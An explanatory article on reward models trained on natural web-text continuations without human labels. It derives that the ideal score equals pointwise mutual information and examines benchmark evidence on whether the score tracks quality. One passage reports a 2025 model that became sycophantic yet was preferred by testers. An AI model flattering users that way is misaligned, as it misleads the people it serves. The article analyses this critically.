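# What reward models trained on natural text continuations measure

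## How a reward model can be trained on raw text without human labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers of language models use the score as a stand-in for human judgement, either to pick the highest-scoring of several responses or to train the language model to write responses that score higher. In this setting, the language model is called the *policy*. The score of a response y to a prompt x is written s(x, y).

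Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on raw web text instead. The models learn to score a passage's true continuation above continuations taken from other passages, so no one has to label the training data. They did fairly well on preference benchmarks and mathematics problems, but it isn't obvious what their scores measure, because being a good answer is only one of many reasons a web page continues the way it does.

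### How human preferences train a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A labeller reads a prompt with two responses and marks one as better. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response need only be better than the other, so both may be wrong. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number.

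The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. Call the chosen response the positive, y⁺, and the rejected one the negative, y⁻. The probability that the positive wins is

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give the positive a 50% probability of being preferred to the negative, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so training lowers the loss by raising the positive's score relative to the negative's. Lambert notes that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change the loss.

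In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model this way and treated its score as a proxy for the "quality" of a response. "Quality" is a reasonable word there because a person judged every pair.

A finished reward model has two main uses. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy itself stays as it was. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Pushed too hard, this can produce repeated text or sudden switches of language, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty. The policy π then maximises the average of

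$$s(x,y) - \lambda\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

over its own responses, where π_ref is a fixed reference model, normally the policy as it was before this training. The average of the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and λ sets the price of moving. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations in 2026 include a penalty of this kind.

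### Why researchers want to do without the labels

Cost is a good reason to avoid human labels but a rather weak reason to avoid labels altogether, because AI labels are much cheaper. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of an AI model's judgement at less than a cent. Fan and colleagues estimate that labelling ten public preference datasets, about 849,000 pairs in total, would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-4o's prices. At a dollar a pair, human labels would cost about $849,000.

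The better argument for avoiding human labels is that they contain errors. Labellers disagree with one another and make mistakes, and their preferences drift as they work and depend on framing, according to *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book. Some errors are also systematic, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that agree with the labeller. Using an AI judge does not solve the problem. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-made data has low noise and high bias, which collecting more data does not average out.

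People also cannot judge some outputs well. A labeller who cannot follow a proof can only report whether it looks convincing. Lambert describes a milder case from 2025, when OpenAI tested a model that had become sycophantic. Testers preferred it in side-by-side comparisons, and only expert testers flagged that it felt off. Raw text may have the same problem, since people wrote most of it too, but the person who wrote out a derivation on a web page may have understood it better than a hired labeller would. Fan and colleagues suggest that large collections of text may already implicitly contain much of what human preferences teach a reward model.

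### The recipe

Fan and colleagues start from FineMath and InfiMM-WebMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. They join the documents into one long stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The first 512 tokens of each chunk become the prefix x, and the remaining 1,024 become the continuation y. They describe the algorithm as using a random breakpoint, but their experiments use this fixed one. The break can therefore fall in the middle of a sentence, and a chunk can run from the end of one document into the start of the next. They train on 11 million tokens in total, which is small by the standards of language models. That makes about 7,000 chunks, roughly the number of rows in the datasets they released on Hugging Face.

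Training uses batches of B chunks, with B = 32 for most of the models. The reward model scores every prefix in the batch against every continuation. Each prefix's own continuation is its positive, and the other continuations in the batch are its negatives, which researchers call in-batch negatives. A batch of 32 gives 32 positive pairs and 992 negative pairs.

For example, a batch of three might contain a word problem about the diagonal of a room, a forum thread on the path light takes through a lens, and a lesson on adding fractions. The scores below are invented, with the positives in bold.

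| | Continuation 1 (room) | Continuation 2 (light) | Continuation 3 (fractions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix 1 (room) | **2.0** | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Prefix 2 (light) | −0.5 | **1.5** | −1.0 |
| Prefix 3 (fractions) | 1.0 | −1.5 | **0.5** |

Comparisons run along the rows. In the first row the true continuation leads by 3.0 and by 1.5, and these two comparisons add 0.05 and 0.20 to the loss. In the third row the text about the room outscores the true continuation, 1.0 to 0.5. That one mistake adds 0.97, more than the other five comparisons together, so it dominates the next adjustment of the model's weights. The full Bradley–Terry loss is the average over all B(B − 1) comparisons:

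$$L_{\text{BT}} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\log\Big(1+e^{\,s(x_i,y_j)-s(x_i,y_i)}\Big).$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of σ for one comparison. The loss for this table is 0.26. Each continuation is the positive in its own row and a negative in every other row.

The loss leaves the general level of each row free. Add 10 to all three scores in the first row and it is still 0.26. Fan and colleagues therefore add a centring penalty, which grows with the square of every score:

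$$L_{\text{centre}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[s(x_i,y_i)^2+\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(x_i,y_j)^2\Big].$$

Training minimises L_BT + c · L_centre, with c = 0.01. In the example, the penalty adds 0.03 to the loss. After the shift of 10 it would add 0.81, so training pulls the row back towards zero. The penalty also helps stop the model from building up very large margins on accidental regularities in web text, which is a noisy source of comparisons.

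Fan and colleagues reason that text from other passages makes a useful negative because continuations from the same stream tend to share topic, vocabulary and formatting, so the model has to learn whether a continuation follows from the prefix. This is plausible when several chunks in a batch come from one long document, but not for the batch above, where the halves can be matched by subject alone. The difficulty of the task therefore depends on which passages end up in the same batch.

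Nobody checks the positive examples either. Fan and colleagues show a sample page from FineMath with a problem about finding the height of a room. The floor is 24 by 48 feet, and the space diagonal (the line from a floor corner to the opposite ceiling corner) is 56 feet. The page gives the correct answer, 16 feet, followed by a request to report mistakes and about a dozen similar problems. If the text is split just after the question, all of this is the true continuation, and the model learns to score all of it highly.

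### What the score might be measuring

That leaves several candidates for what the score tracks, and a little probability helps to keep them apart. Write p(y|x) for the probability that y follows the particular prefix x in natural text, and p(y) for the probability of meeting y after a prefix picked at random. The pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the two:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y).$$

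The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a prefix and a continuation is positive when the prefix makes the continuation more likely than usual, and zero when the prefix doesn't change its probability. Averaging the PMI of single pairs over all naturally occurring pairs in a collection of text gives the mutual information, which measures how much information a prefix gives, on average, about what comes next.

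*Quality* is how correct and useful a response is, regardless of how common it is in text. *Contextual predictability* is how probable the response is given the prompt, measured by log p(y|x). *Specificity* is how much better the response fits this prompt than prompts in general, measured by PMI.

In this example, the prompt is the room problem, and there are four responses. The first, "The height is 16 feet," is correct. The second, "The height is 8 feet," is wrong but tempting, because 56 minus 48 is 8 and many rooms are about that high. The third is a stock phrase, "Thank you for your question." The fourth repeats the prompt. The probabilities are again invented, and the logarithms are to base 10, so a PMI of 5 means that the prompt makes the response 100,000 times more likely.

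| Response | Correct and useful? | p(y\|x) | p(y) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 5 |
| Wrong answer on the topic | No | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 million | 5 |
| Stock phrase | No | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 0 |
| Repetition of the prompt | No | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a trillion | 9 |

The correct answer ranks highest on quality, and the stock phrase ranks highest on contextual predictability, which also places the wrong answer above the right one. The repetition ranks highest on specificity, because hardly any other prompt would lead to those exact words. Specificity does not distinguish 16 feet from 8 feet. With other numbers the properties would agree more often, though their definitions do not require them to. For instance, on web pages where most writers get the sum right, the correct answer would also be more predictable than the wrong one.

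A fourth candidate is that the score measures whatever separates the positives from the negatives that the researchers chose, rather than a fixed property such as quality or specificity. The score would then change if they chose differently. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) suggests this reading. It applies the same idea to images and captions but changes where most of the negatives come from. A typical negative is the true caption with one detail altered, so that two brown horses stand beside a blue fence instead of a red one. Both captions have the same topic, so topic can't be used to tell them apart. The procedure that supplies the negatives is called the negative sampler, written q.

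A policy trained on the score will produce more of whatever the score measures, so a developer needs to know what that is. Success at the training task doesn't show this, because training compares the true continuation with text from other passages, while best-of-N selection compares N attempts at the same prompt, nearly all of them on topic. A reward model could be excellent at distinguishing a continuation about the room from one about fractions and still rank the answers 16 feet and 8 feet no better than chance.

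## What the training loss converges to

Given unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, the loss alone determines how a reward model ranks the responses to a prompt. It ranks them by a density ratio, which is a response's probability among the positives for that prompt divided by its probability among the negatives. With in-batch negatives, the score is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between prompt and response, plus a constant that can differ between prompts. So in the ideal case, a reward model trained on raw text measures how specific a response is to its prompt. Several of the conditions behind this result fail for a model trained on 11 million tokens, so it's less clear how much of the result applies to such a model.

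### Deriving the best possible score

For a single prompt x, training draws a positive from p(y|x) and, independently, a negative from the sampler q(y). With in-batch negatives from random passages, q(y) is simply p(y). (If neighbouring chunks of one document share a batch, q depends on the prompt as well, and so does the answer.)

Take any two responses, a and b, and let δ be a's lead over b, s(x, a) − s(x, b). The two can meet in either order. With probability p(a|x)q(b), a is the positive and b the negative, and the comparison costs log(1 + e^(−δ)). With probability p(b|x)q(a), the roles are reversed and it costs log(1 + e^δ). Li and colleagues prove their version of the result by adding the two orders together:

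$$p(a\mid x)\,q(b)\,\log\big(1+e^{-\delta}\big)+p(b\mid x)\,q(a)\,\log\big(1+e^{\delta}\big).$$

A large lead for a is cheap in the first order and expensive in the second, so the best lead depends on how often each order occurs. Differentiating with respect to δ and setting the result to zero gives

$$\sigma(\delta^*)=\frac{p(a\mid x)\,q(b)}{p(a\mid x)\,q(b)+p(b\mid x)\,q(a)}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of a-versus-b comparisons in which a is the positive. In other words, the best model predicts the actual win rate of a over b. Taking the log-odds of both sides turns this into a statement about scores:

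$$\delta^*=\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{q(a)}-\log\frac{p(b\mid x)}{q(b)}.$$

The cost is a strictly convex function of δ, so this is its only minimum. One score can reach the minimum for every pair at once, because the right-hand side is a quantity that depends on a, minus the same quantity for b. That score is

$$s^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y)}+\varphi(x),$$

where φ(x) can be any function of the prompt, since it cancels whenever two responses to the same prompt meet. If q(y) is p(y), the first term is the PMI.

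A group of people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever the Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses the developers sampled for comparison. But with natural text the Bradley–Terry model is exact, because the way training draws the pairs guarantees that the win rates come from underlying scores.

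### An example with two prompts

Suppose a corpus contains two equally common prompts and only three responses. One response is a stock phrase that follows each prompt half the time. Response 1 mostly follows prompt 1, and response 2 mostly follows prompt 2. The PMIs below use natural logarithms, so a PMI of 1 nat means that the response is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely after the prompt as it is overall.

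| Response | Probability after prompt 1 | Probability after prompt 2 | p(y) | PMI with prompt 1 | PMI with prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Response 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | +0.47 | −0.92 |
| Response 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.92 | +0.47 |

After prompt 1, the stock phrase is the most probable response, but response 1 has the highest score. Response 1 is the positive and the stock phrase the negative in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the comparisons for this prompt, and the reverse happens in 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5%. The stock phrase appears as a negative as often as it appears as a positive, and response 1 scores higher because it is the positive in 62% of the comparisons between the two. The difference between their scores in the table is 0.47, the logarithm of 20/12.5.

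The mutual information of this corpus is the average PMI, 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.47 − 0.1 × 0.92, or about 0.10 nats. Because this is so low, even the ideal model has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.64, only slightly below the log 2 (about 0.69) of a model that gives every response the same score. A developer might therefore mistake the best possible loss on this corpus for a sign that training had failed.

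### The free offset, and what the centring penalty does to it

The offset φ(x) is the free row level in Fan and colleagues' loss. It doesn't affect best-of-N selection, where all the candidates answer one prompt, but it means that scores from different prompts can't be compared directly. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't mean that the first response fits its prompt better, and a rule such as "discard everything below zero" would be arbitrary.

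Li and colleagues use a different loss, in which the offset is not free. Their batches hold eight images, each with a true caption and an altered one, and the loss compares every true caption with every altered caption in the batch:

$$L=\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\Big(1+e^{-\beta\,(s(x_i,y_i^+)-s(x_j,y_j^-))}\Big).$$

Most of these comparisons involve two different images. If the model added 10 to all its scores for one image, that image's altered caption would score higher than the true captions of other images, and the loss would rise. The only shift that leaves this loss unchanged adds the same amount to every score for every image, so a single global constant replaces φ(x). With β set to 0.1, the ideal score is also ten times the log density ratio.

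Preference data rarely compares responses to different prompts, but *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) finds no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt.

In the matrix loss, one comparison in eight sets a true caption against an altered copy of itself. The two draws are then not independent, so the derivation above doesn't cover these comparisons. Li and colleagues give a small example where this changes the result. Two captions have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the edit always turns each into the other. The independent comparisons alone would put the captions log 16 ≈ 2.8 apart, and adding the dependent ones reduces the gap to log 11 ≈ 2.4. In-batch text negatives avoid this problem because a continuation is never compared with an edited copy of itself.

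Fan and colleagues fix the offset φ(x) with the centring penalty. Because the Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on φ(x), even a tiny penalty determines it completely. At the optimum, the average score of the positives and the average score of the negatives sum to zero for every prompt. The resulting score is not quite the PMI, whose two averages need not sum to zero, and the offset can still differ between prompts.

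The penalty also shrinks the scores, and here it has a much larger effect. Suppose a model separates positives from negatives perfectly and gives every positive the score m and every negative −m. Without a penalty, a larger m always lowers the loss, so m grows for as long as training continues. With c = 0.01, the total is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-2m}\big)+0.02\,m^2,$$

which is lowest at m ≈ 1.7, a gap of about 3.4 between positive and negative. Fan and colleagues report a gap of around 4 on validation text with the penalty, and a much larger one without it. The size of the gap therefore mostly reflects their choice of c. It can't be read as a measurement, in nats, of how well a prefix predicts its continuation. They also scored some of their data with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on curated preference pairs, and found a gap of about 4 there too. They take this as a sign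 that the penalty gives a sensible range, but a different c would have broken the match.

The penalty made a considerable difference to best-of-N selection, although in theory shrinking the scores should have no effect. For an unrestricted network, the penalised score is still an increasing function of the density ratio within each prompt, so the same response scores highest. When Fan and colleagues used their reward models to choose among answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the gain from selection was 5.2 points with the penalty and 2.8 without it. Accuracy with the unpenalised model peaked at a small N and eventually fell below that of picking at random. A change of scale alone can't explain these results, so the two networks must have learned different rankings, and at least one of them was some way from the ideal optimum.

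### Where the density ratio comes from

Learning a density by telling data from noise is an older idea than language-model rewards. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) wanted to fit statistical models whose probabilities do not automatically sum to one, and whose normalising constant takes too much computation to calculate. They mixed real data with samples from a known noise distribution and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier's log-odds converge to the log ratio of the data density to the noise density. Adding the log of the known noise density to the log-odds therefore gives the log density of the data.

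Reward models trained on web text don't add log p(y) back to the score, because nobody has a formula for p(y), the probability of a whole web passage. The score therefore remains the log of the ratio p(y|x)/p(y), plus the usual offset. Adding an estimate of log p(y) would change the score to log p(y|x), the passage's predictability in context, plus the same offset.

Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, extended the method to outputs that depend on an input. They compared a version that classifies each input-output pair separately as real or noise with one that picks the real output from a list of candidates for the same input. The second, ranking version works under weaker assumptions, because any constant that depends only on the input, which here is φ(x) again, cancels when candidates for that input are compared. Li and colleagues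 read their own loss as a form of ranking noise-contrastive estimation. Fan and colleagues' loss fits that description even more closely, because it only compares continuations of the same prefix.

The in-batch version became popular through van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), who introduced a loss called InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They weren't trying to build reward models. They wanted networks to learn useful features of speech, images and text by picking out the true future of a sequence from a set of alternatives. InfoNCE uses a softmax, which turns the scores of all B candidates into probabilities that sum to one:

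$$L_{\text{NCE}}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_{j}e^{s(x_i,y_j)}}.$$

The softmax loss compares the true continuation with all the others at once, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss compares it with one at a time. With unlimited data and an unrestricted network, both are minimised by the PMI plus an arbitrary offset for each prompt. During training, however, the softmax loss gives most weight to the highest-scoring wrong candidates in each row, while the Bradley–Terry loss weights each comparison according to its own score gap alone.

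### Why the log B ceiling doesn't apply to the score

InfoNCE also gives an estimate of mutual information. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that log B − L_NCE is, on average, no greater than the true mutual information, so a low loss is evidence that the prompt and the continuation share a lot of information. But the loss can't fall below zero, so the estimate can't exceed log B, which is 3.5 nats for a batch of 32. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole et al., 2019) examines this limit alongside other estimators. InfoNCE has low variance, but it must underestimate the mutual information when the true value exceeds log B. Estimators without this ceiling tend to have very high variance when the mutual information is large.

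A reward model trained with batches of 32 can represent a PMI above 3.5 nats. The ceiling limits an estimate computed from the average softmax loss, not the individual scores. At the optimum, those scores equal the PMI (plus the offset) however large it is, for any batch size of two or more.

With two candidates, the softmax loss and the Bradley–Terry loss are the same formula, so log 2 − L_BT is also a lower bound on mutual information. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, an anonymous conference submission, similarly derives the reward-model loss from a mutual-information bound with one positive and one negative. The ceiling on this bound is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats rather than log B, and a larger batch doesn't raise it because L_BT averages over separate pairs. In the two-prompt example, the bound is 0.69 − 0.64 = 0.05 nats, about half the true value. The Bradley–Terry loss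 is therefore a poor estimator of mutual information at any batch size, but this doesn't prevent the model from learning the score.

Another limit on what the data can certify applies to any loss. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use N samples to guarantee with high confidence a lower bound on mutual information much larger than the order of log N. For the roughly 7,200 chunks in Fan and colleagues' training data, log N is about 9 nats. The scores themselves can take any value, but the data can't confirm that the extreme ones are right.

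### Which features drop out of the score

The density ratio also determines how much weight the ideal score gives to a feature that shouldn't matter, such as length or formatting. Li and colleagues credit the NeurIPS 2026 version of Fan and colleagues' paper with an "invariance theorem" on this point, and describe their own result as a restatement of it for the matrix loss. The February 2026 preprint doesn't contain the theorem, but the weight can be derived from the density ratio.

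Split a response into its content u and a feature v, which could be its length. The log ratio then splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y)}=\log\frac{p(u\mid x)}{q(u)}+\log\frac{p(v\mid u,x)}{q(v\mid u)}.$$

The second part is everything the feature adds to the score. It is zero if, among responses with the same content, the feature is distributed the same way in positives and negatives. It can be nonzero even when the feature's overall frequencies match. In an example from Li and colleagues, half of the positives and half of the negatives are short. There are two kinds of content, and positives are usually short for the first kind and long for the second, while negatives are the reverse. For the first kind, a short response is four times as common among the positives as among the negatives, and a long one is a quarter as common. The ideal score therefore depends heavily on length,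 although length alone can't separate positives from negatives.

With in-batch negatives, each feature is as common among the negatives as among the positives, because every continuation serves as a positive for its own prefix and as a negative for the others. A feature that is equally common after every prefix therefore cancels out of the ideal score, as correctness would if it were equally common too, while features that the prefix predicts remain. For example, a prefix from a forum thread makes usernames and dates more likely in the continuation, so even the ideal score rewards a response for looking like a forum thread when the prompt does. That is a correct prediction about web pages, but a user who pastes a forum question into a chatbot probably doesn't want the answer in that format.

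All the continuations in Fan and colleagues' data are 1,024 tokens long, so length never distinguishes a positive from a negative. Li and colleagues point out that comparisons which hold a feature fixed leave its weight undetermined. The loss would be the same for a model that favors short answers and one that penalizes them, as long as both give the same scores to texts of 1,024 tokens. In the best-of-N tests on mathematics problems, Fan and colleagues capped the answers at 512 tokens, so every answer the reward model ranked was at most half as long as the continuations it was trained on.

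### Where the ideal breaks down

Length is one example of a wider problem: the formula only covers responses that occur in the training distribution. If a response occurs in the corpus but never after prompt x, then p(y|x) is zero and its ideal score is minus infinity. No finite score minimises the loss, so the gap between its score and those of real continuations keeps widening until a penalty or the end of training stops it. If a response occurs nowhere in the corpus, both probabilities are zero and the ratio is undefined. Most answers written by a language model are of this kind. Any string has some tiny probability of appearing on a web page, but training never tests the scores of strings that are absent from the corpus. A reward model that ranks sixteen attempts at a word problem is therefore extrapolating from web pages, and the derivation doesn't determine how it extrapolates.

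Almost every continuation in the training set occurs once, after one prefix. Taken literally, the data imply that each prefix has exactly one possible continuation, and a sufficiently flexible network could drive the loss towards zero by memorising the pairs. The penalty partly prevents this, as does the small amount of training. Eleven million tokens fill only about 224 batches of 32 chunks, and Fan and colleagues use a learning rate of one millionth. Such a short run changes a pretrained language model only slightly, so much of what the score responds to probably comes from features the network already had.

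Real networks also can't represent every function. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues train only a linear layer on top of a frozen network, with 2,048 adjustable numbers in the smallest model. Such a scorer can't reproduce the full density ratio. With a fixed quadratic penalty on its weights, it converges to a weighted average of the differences between positives and negatives, in which the pairs it still gets wrong count most. The result therefore depends directly on which pairs the developers choose and how often each kind appears. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* describes a similar situation, in which no score fits all the preferences and the best compromise depends on the sampling. A larger network with all its weights trainable should come closer to the ratio, but nobody has shown how close Fan and colleagues' 1-billion to 7-billion-parameter models get.

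Even a perfect network would need more data to learn large differences between responses. Training makes about 222,000 comparisons, 31 for each of roughly 7,200 prefixes. The natural logarithm of 222,000 is 12.3, which puts the largest measurable difference at about 12 nats. If two responses are 12 nats apart, the less likely order turns up about once in 160,000 comparisons, so the whole dataset would contain one or two examples of it even if every comparison were of this type. At 15 nats it turns up once in 3.3 million, and there is too little data to distinguish 15 nats from 20. The real limit is below 12 nats, because comparisons within a batch reuse the same texts and are not independent. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained with batches of 8, which reduces the number of comparisons to about 50,000.

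The true ratios are probably larger than this. The PMI of a long passage is the sum of the amounts by which the prefix raises each token's log-probability, given the tokens before it. If the prefix raises it by just 0.02 nats per token on average, the PMI of a 1,024-token continuation is about 20 nats. So for most pairs of unrelated passages, the data can show that the true continuation fits much better but provide very little information about how much better.

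Sun and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for reward models in general. They bound the error in a learned score difference when a neural network scores fixed numerical representations of the text. The bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is a probability between the true and the predicted chance that the first response wins. This factor is 4 when the two responses are evenly matched and about 160,000 when they are 12 nats apart. The bound also tightens more slowly when the representation has more dimensions, and it guarantees very little for the thousands of dimensions in a modern language model. They point out that selecting the best response only requires the right order, so a model can misjudge large gaps badly and still be useful.

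They therefore advise comparing responses whose rewards are fairly close. Score differences are the log-odds of the win probabilities, which grow without bound in magnitude as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so a small error in the probability becomes a large error in the score. The model also learns little from comparisons with in-batch negatives that score far below the positive, as they often do. Once the model scores a true continuation 5 nats above a passage on another subject, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is less than 1% of its maximum. For two on-topic answers with nearly equal scores, it would be about half the maximum, but batches of random web pages rarely contain two plausible answers to the same question.

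## The case that the score tracks quality

The case that the score tracks quality rests on what the trained models can do, although in theory a reward model trained on web text should learn specificity. Fan and colleagues report that their models recognise right answers more often than chance, pick better solutions from a policy's attempts, and train policies that solve more mathematics problems. From these results, they suggest that text may already contain much of what models learn from human preferences. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly claim that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model.

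A reward model can't lower its loss just by recognising correct mathematics or clear writing, because the in-batch negatives are as good as the positives. If it learns about quality, it must do so indirectly, by learning which continuations follow from which text. This is plausible for mathematics. Suppose a chunk breaks off partway through the room problem, after the writer has squared the diagonal to get 3,136 and the sides of the floor to get 576 and 2,304. The true continuation subtracts the two smaller squares from 3,136 to get 256, then takes the square root to get 16. If another continuation in the batch also works out the height of a room, the reward model can't pick the true one by topic alone. It has to learn which numbers fit, which is close to checking a calculation.

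Fan and colleagues chose mathematical text mainly because it lets them separate in-domain from out-of-domain results, but they also say its logical structure may make the training signal a little less ambiguous. They describe the signal in web text as "continuation consistency and local coherence", a more modest description than "quality". A score for coherence (how well a response follows from its prompt) would often agree with a score for quality, so the most informative results come from comparing a correct answer with wrong answers that are just as coherent.

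### Scores on preference benchmarks

The main benchmark is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five of them, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes if it gives the right one the highest score. Guessing therefore gets 25%. The older RewardBench compares two responses at a time, so guessing gets 50%.

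Fan and colleagues trained reward models starting from four pretrained networks, called backbones. The two Llama backbones are base models, trained only to predict text. The two Qwen backbones are instruction-tuned, meaning their developer had already trained them to answer requests.

For comparison, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on 26 million preference pairs. People checked a small core of these pairs, using search engines and running code where necessary, and language models labelled or filtered most of the rest. The last column shows the Llama-based Skywork model closest in size.

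| Backbone | RewardBench (chance 50) | RewardBench 2 (chance 25) | Skywork on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.0 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.6 | 36.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 70.0 | 46.2 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.8 | 57.0 | 84.1 |

All four web-text models beat chance on both benchmarks, which is impressive for models trained on 11 million tokens of unlabelled text. But they are far behind models trained on preferences. Even the best of them, at 57.0, scores below the smallest Skywork model, which has 0.6 billion parameters and scores 61.3. Fan and colleagues stress that each model ranks in the top ten for its size on RewardBench 2, but their smallest model is third out of only four in its size group.

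The table also shows that the backbone matters a great deal. At 3 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned Qwen model scores ten points more than the Llama base model after the same web-text training. Malik and colleagues found that reward models trained on ordinary preference data also do better when built on instruction-tuned networks than on the matching base models. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct makes particularly good reward models for mathematics. Instruction tuning usually relies on human-written examples or human preferences, so the two highest scores in the table don't isolate what a model can learn from text alone. The Llama results are better evidence of that, and they are only 8 to 11 points above chance.

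### How large the gains are, and where they come from

Fan and colleagues' main result is an average gain of up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2 with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The gain was 16.1 points on mathematics, 5.4 on safety and 7.4 on the remaining subsets. These figures are for their preferred settings. Smaller batches or a different way of splitting the text gave a smaller average gain.

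Before training, the models scored essentially at chance. Five untrained reward models, each with a different random scoring layer, averaged about 26% (95% confidence interval 22.3% to 29.7%). Based on its final score of 36.2, the 3-billion-parameter model would have started at about 28.5, if both figures come from the same run.

The gains that Fan and colleagues report also use the best result reached during training. Different subsets seem to have peaked at different times, because the separate gains average 8.5 to 8.7 points, depending on whether the average covers all six subsets or only five. Choosing the best of many noisy measurements exaggerates improvement, but it can't account for the whole result. On the 183 mathematics prompts, a gain of 16.1 points means about 29 more correct choices, while the standard error of a single measurement is only about seven prompts.

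They also found that a better corpus helps more. Training on FineMath, which they consider higher quality, produced the gains above, while training on InfiMM-WebMath produced gains of 14.2 points on mathematics, 4.4 on safety and 5.3 on average. We would expect this if the score tracked the quality of its positive examples. But the two parts of a cleaner page are also more closely connected, with fewer menus and unrelated links between them, so a model learning coherence would benefit too. The difference on mathematics is also small, at three or four prompts.

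The mathematics subset is the best benchmark evidence that the score tracks quality, because all four responses attempt the same problem and so don't differ in topic. A preference for responses in which each step follows from the last could help, since that is a large part of being correct in mathematics. But a score that measured only how predictable a response is would also do better than chance here. Malik and colleagues first identified right answers by majority vote among samples from strong language models, then checked every example by hand. The right response therefore tends to contain the answer that language models give most often.

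Results on some of the other subsets are weaker evidence that the score tracks quality. In Focus, Malik and colleagues made the wrong responses by slightly rewriting the prompt and having a model answer the altered version. Recognising that a response belongs to a different prompt is almost exactly what in-batch training teaches. Focus is the largest subset, with 495 prompts.

The safety gain is the most surprising, since nothing in a collection of mathematics pages seems to teach a model when to refuse a harmful request. Fan and colleagues treat it as a sign that the learned signal transfers beyond mathematics. The gain could also arise because the model scores shorter responses higher. In this subset, the right response declines a request and the three wrong ones comply, and refusals are often shorter. Training on continuations of equal length does not prevent this.

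In work on images and captions, Li and colleagues trained scorers on two sizes of the same backbone with the same recipe. One scored 99.8% on the safety and bias part of a multimodal benchmark, and the other scored 18.7%. The link between score and response length changed sign between the two, and they call all the safety and bias results a length artefact. Their benchmark and training method differ from those used for text, so this doesn't show that the 5.4-point safety gain on text has the same cause. But that gain shouldn't count for much until someone has checked it against response length.

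### Web text before human preferences

A reward model might be a useful starting point for learning human preferences even if its own scores are mediocre. In an experiment added to the second version of their paper, Fan and colleagues trained three 3-billion-parameter Llama models on the same curated preference data: the base model, one that had first gone through reward training on web text, and Meta's instruction-tuned model. The table gives the gains on RewardBench 2, this time at the end of training.

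| Starting point | Mathematics | Safety | Other subsets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +19.7 | +8.1 | +1.6 | +6.5 |
| Web-text reward model | +21.4 | +24.4 | +2.0 | +10.4 |
| Instruction-tuned model | +19.4 | +22.6 | +7.8 | +13.1 |

The web-text stage therefore closes more than half of the gap between the base model and the instruction-tuned one without using labels. For a developer with a limited budget, this may be the most useful result in the paper.

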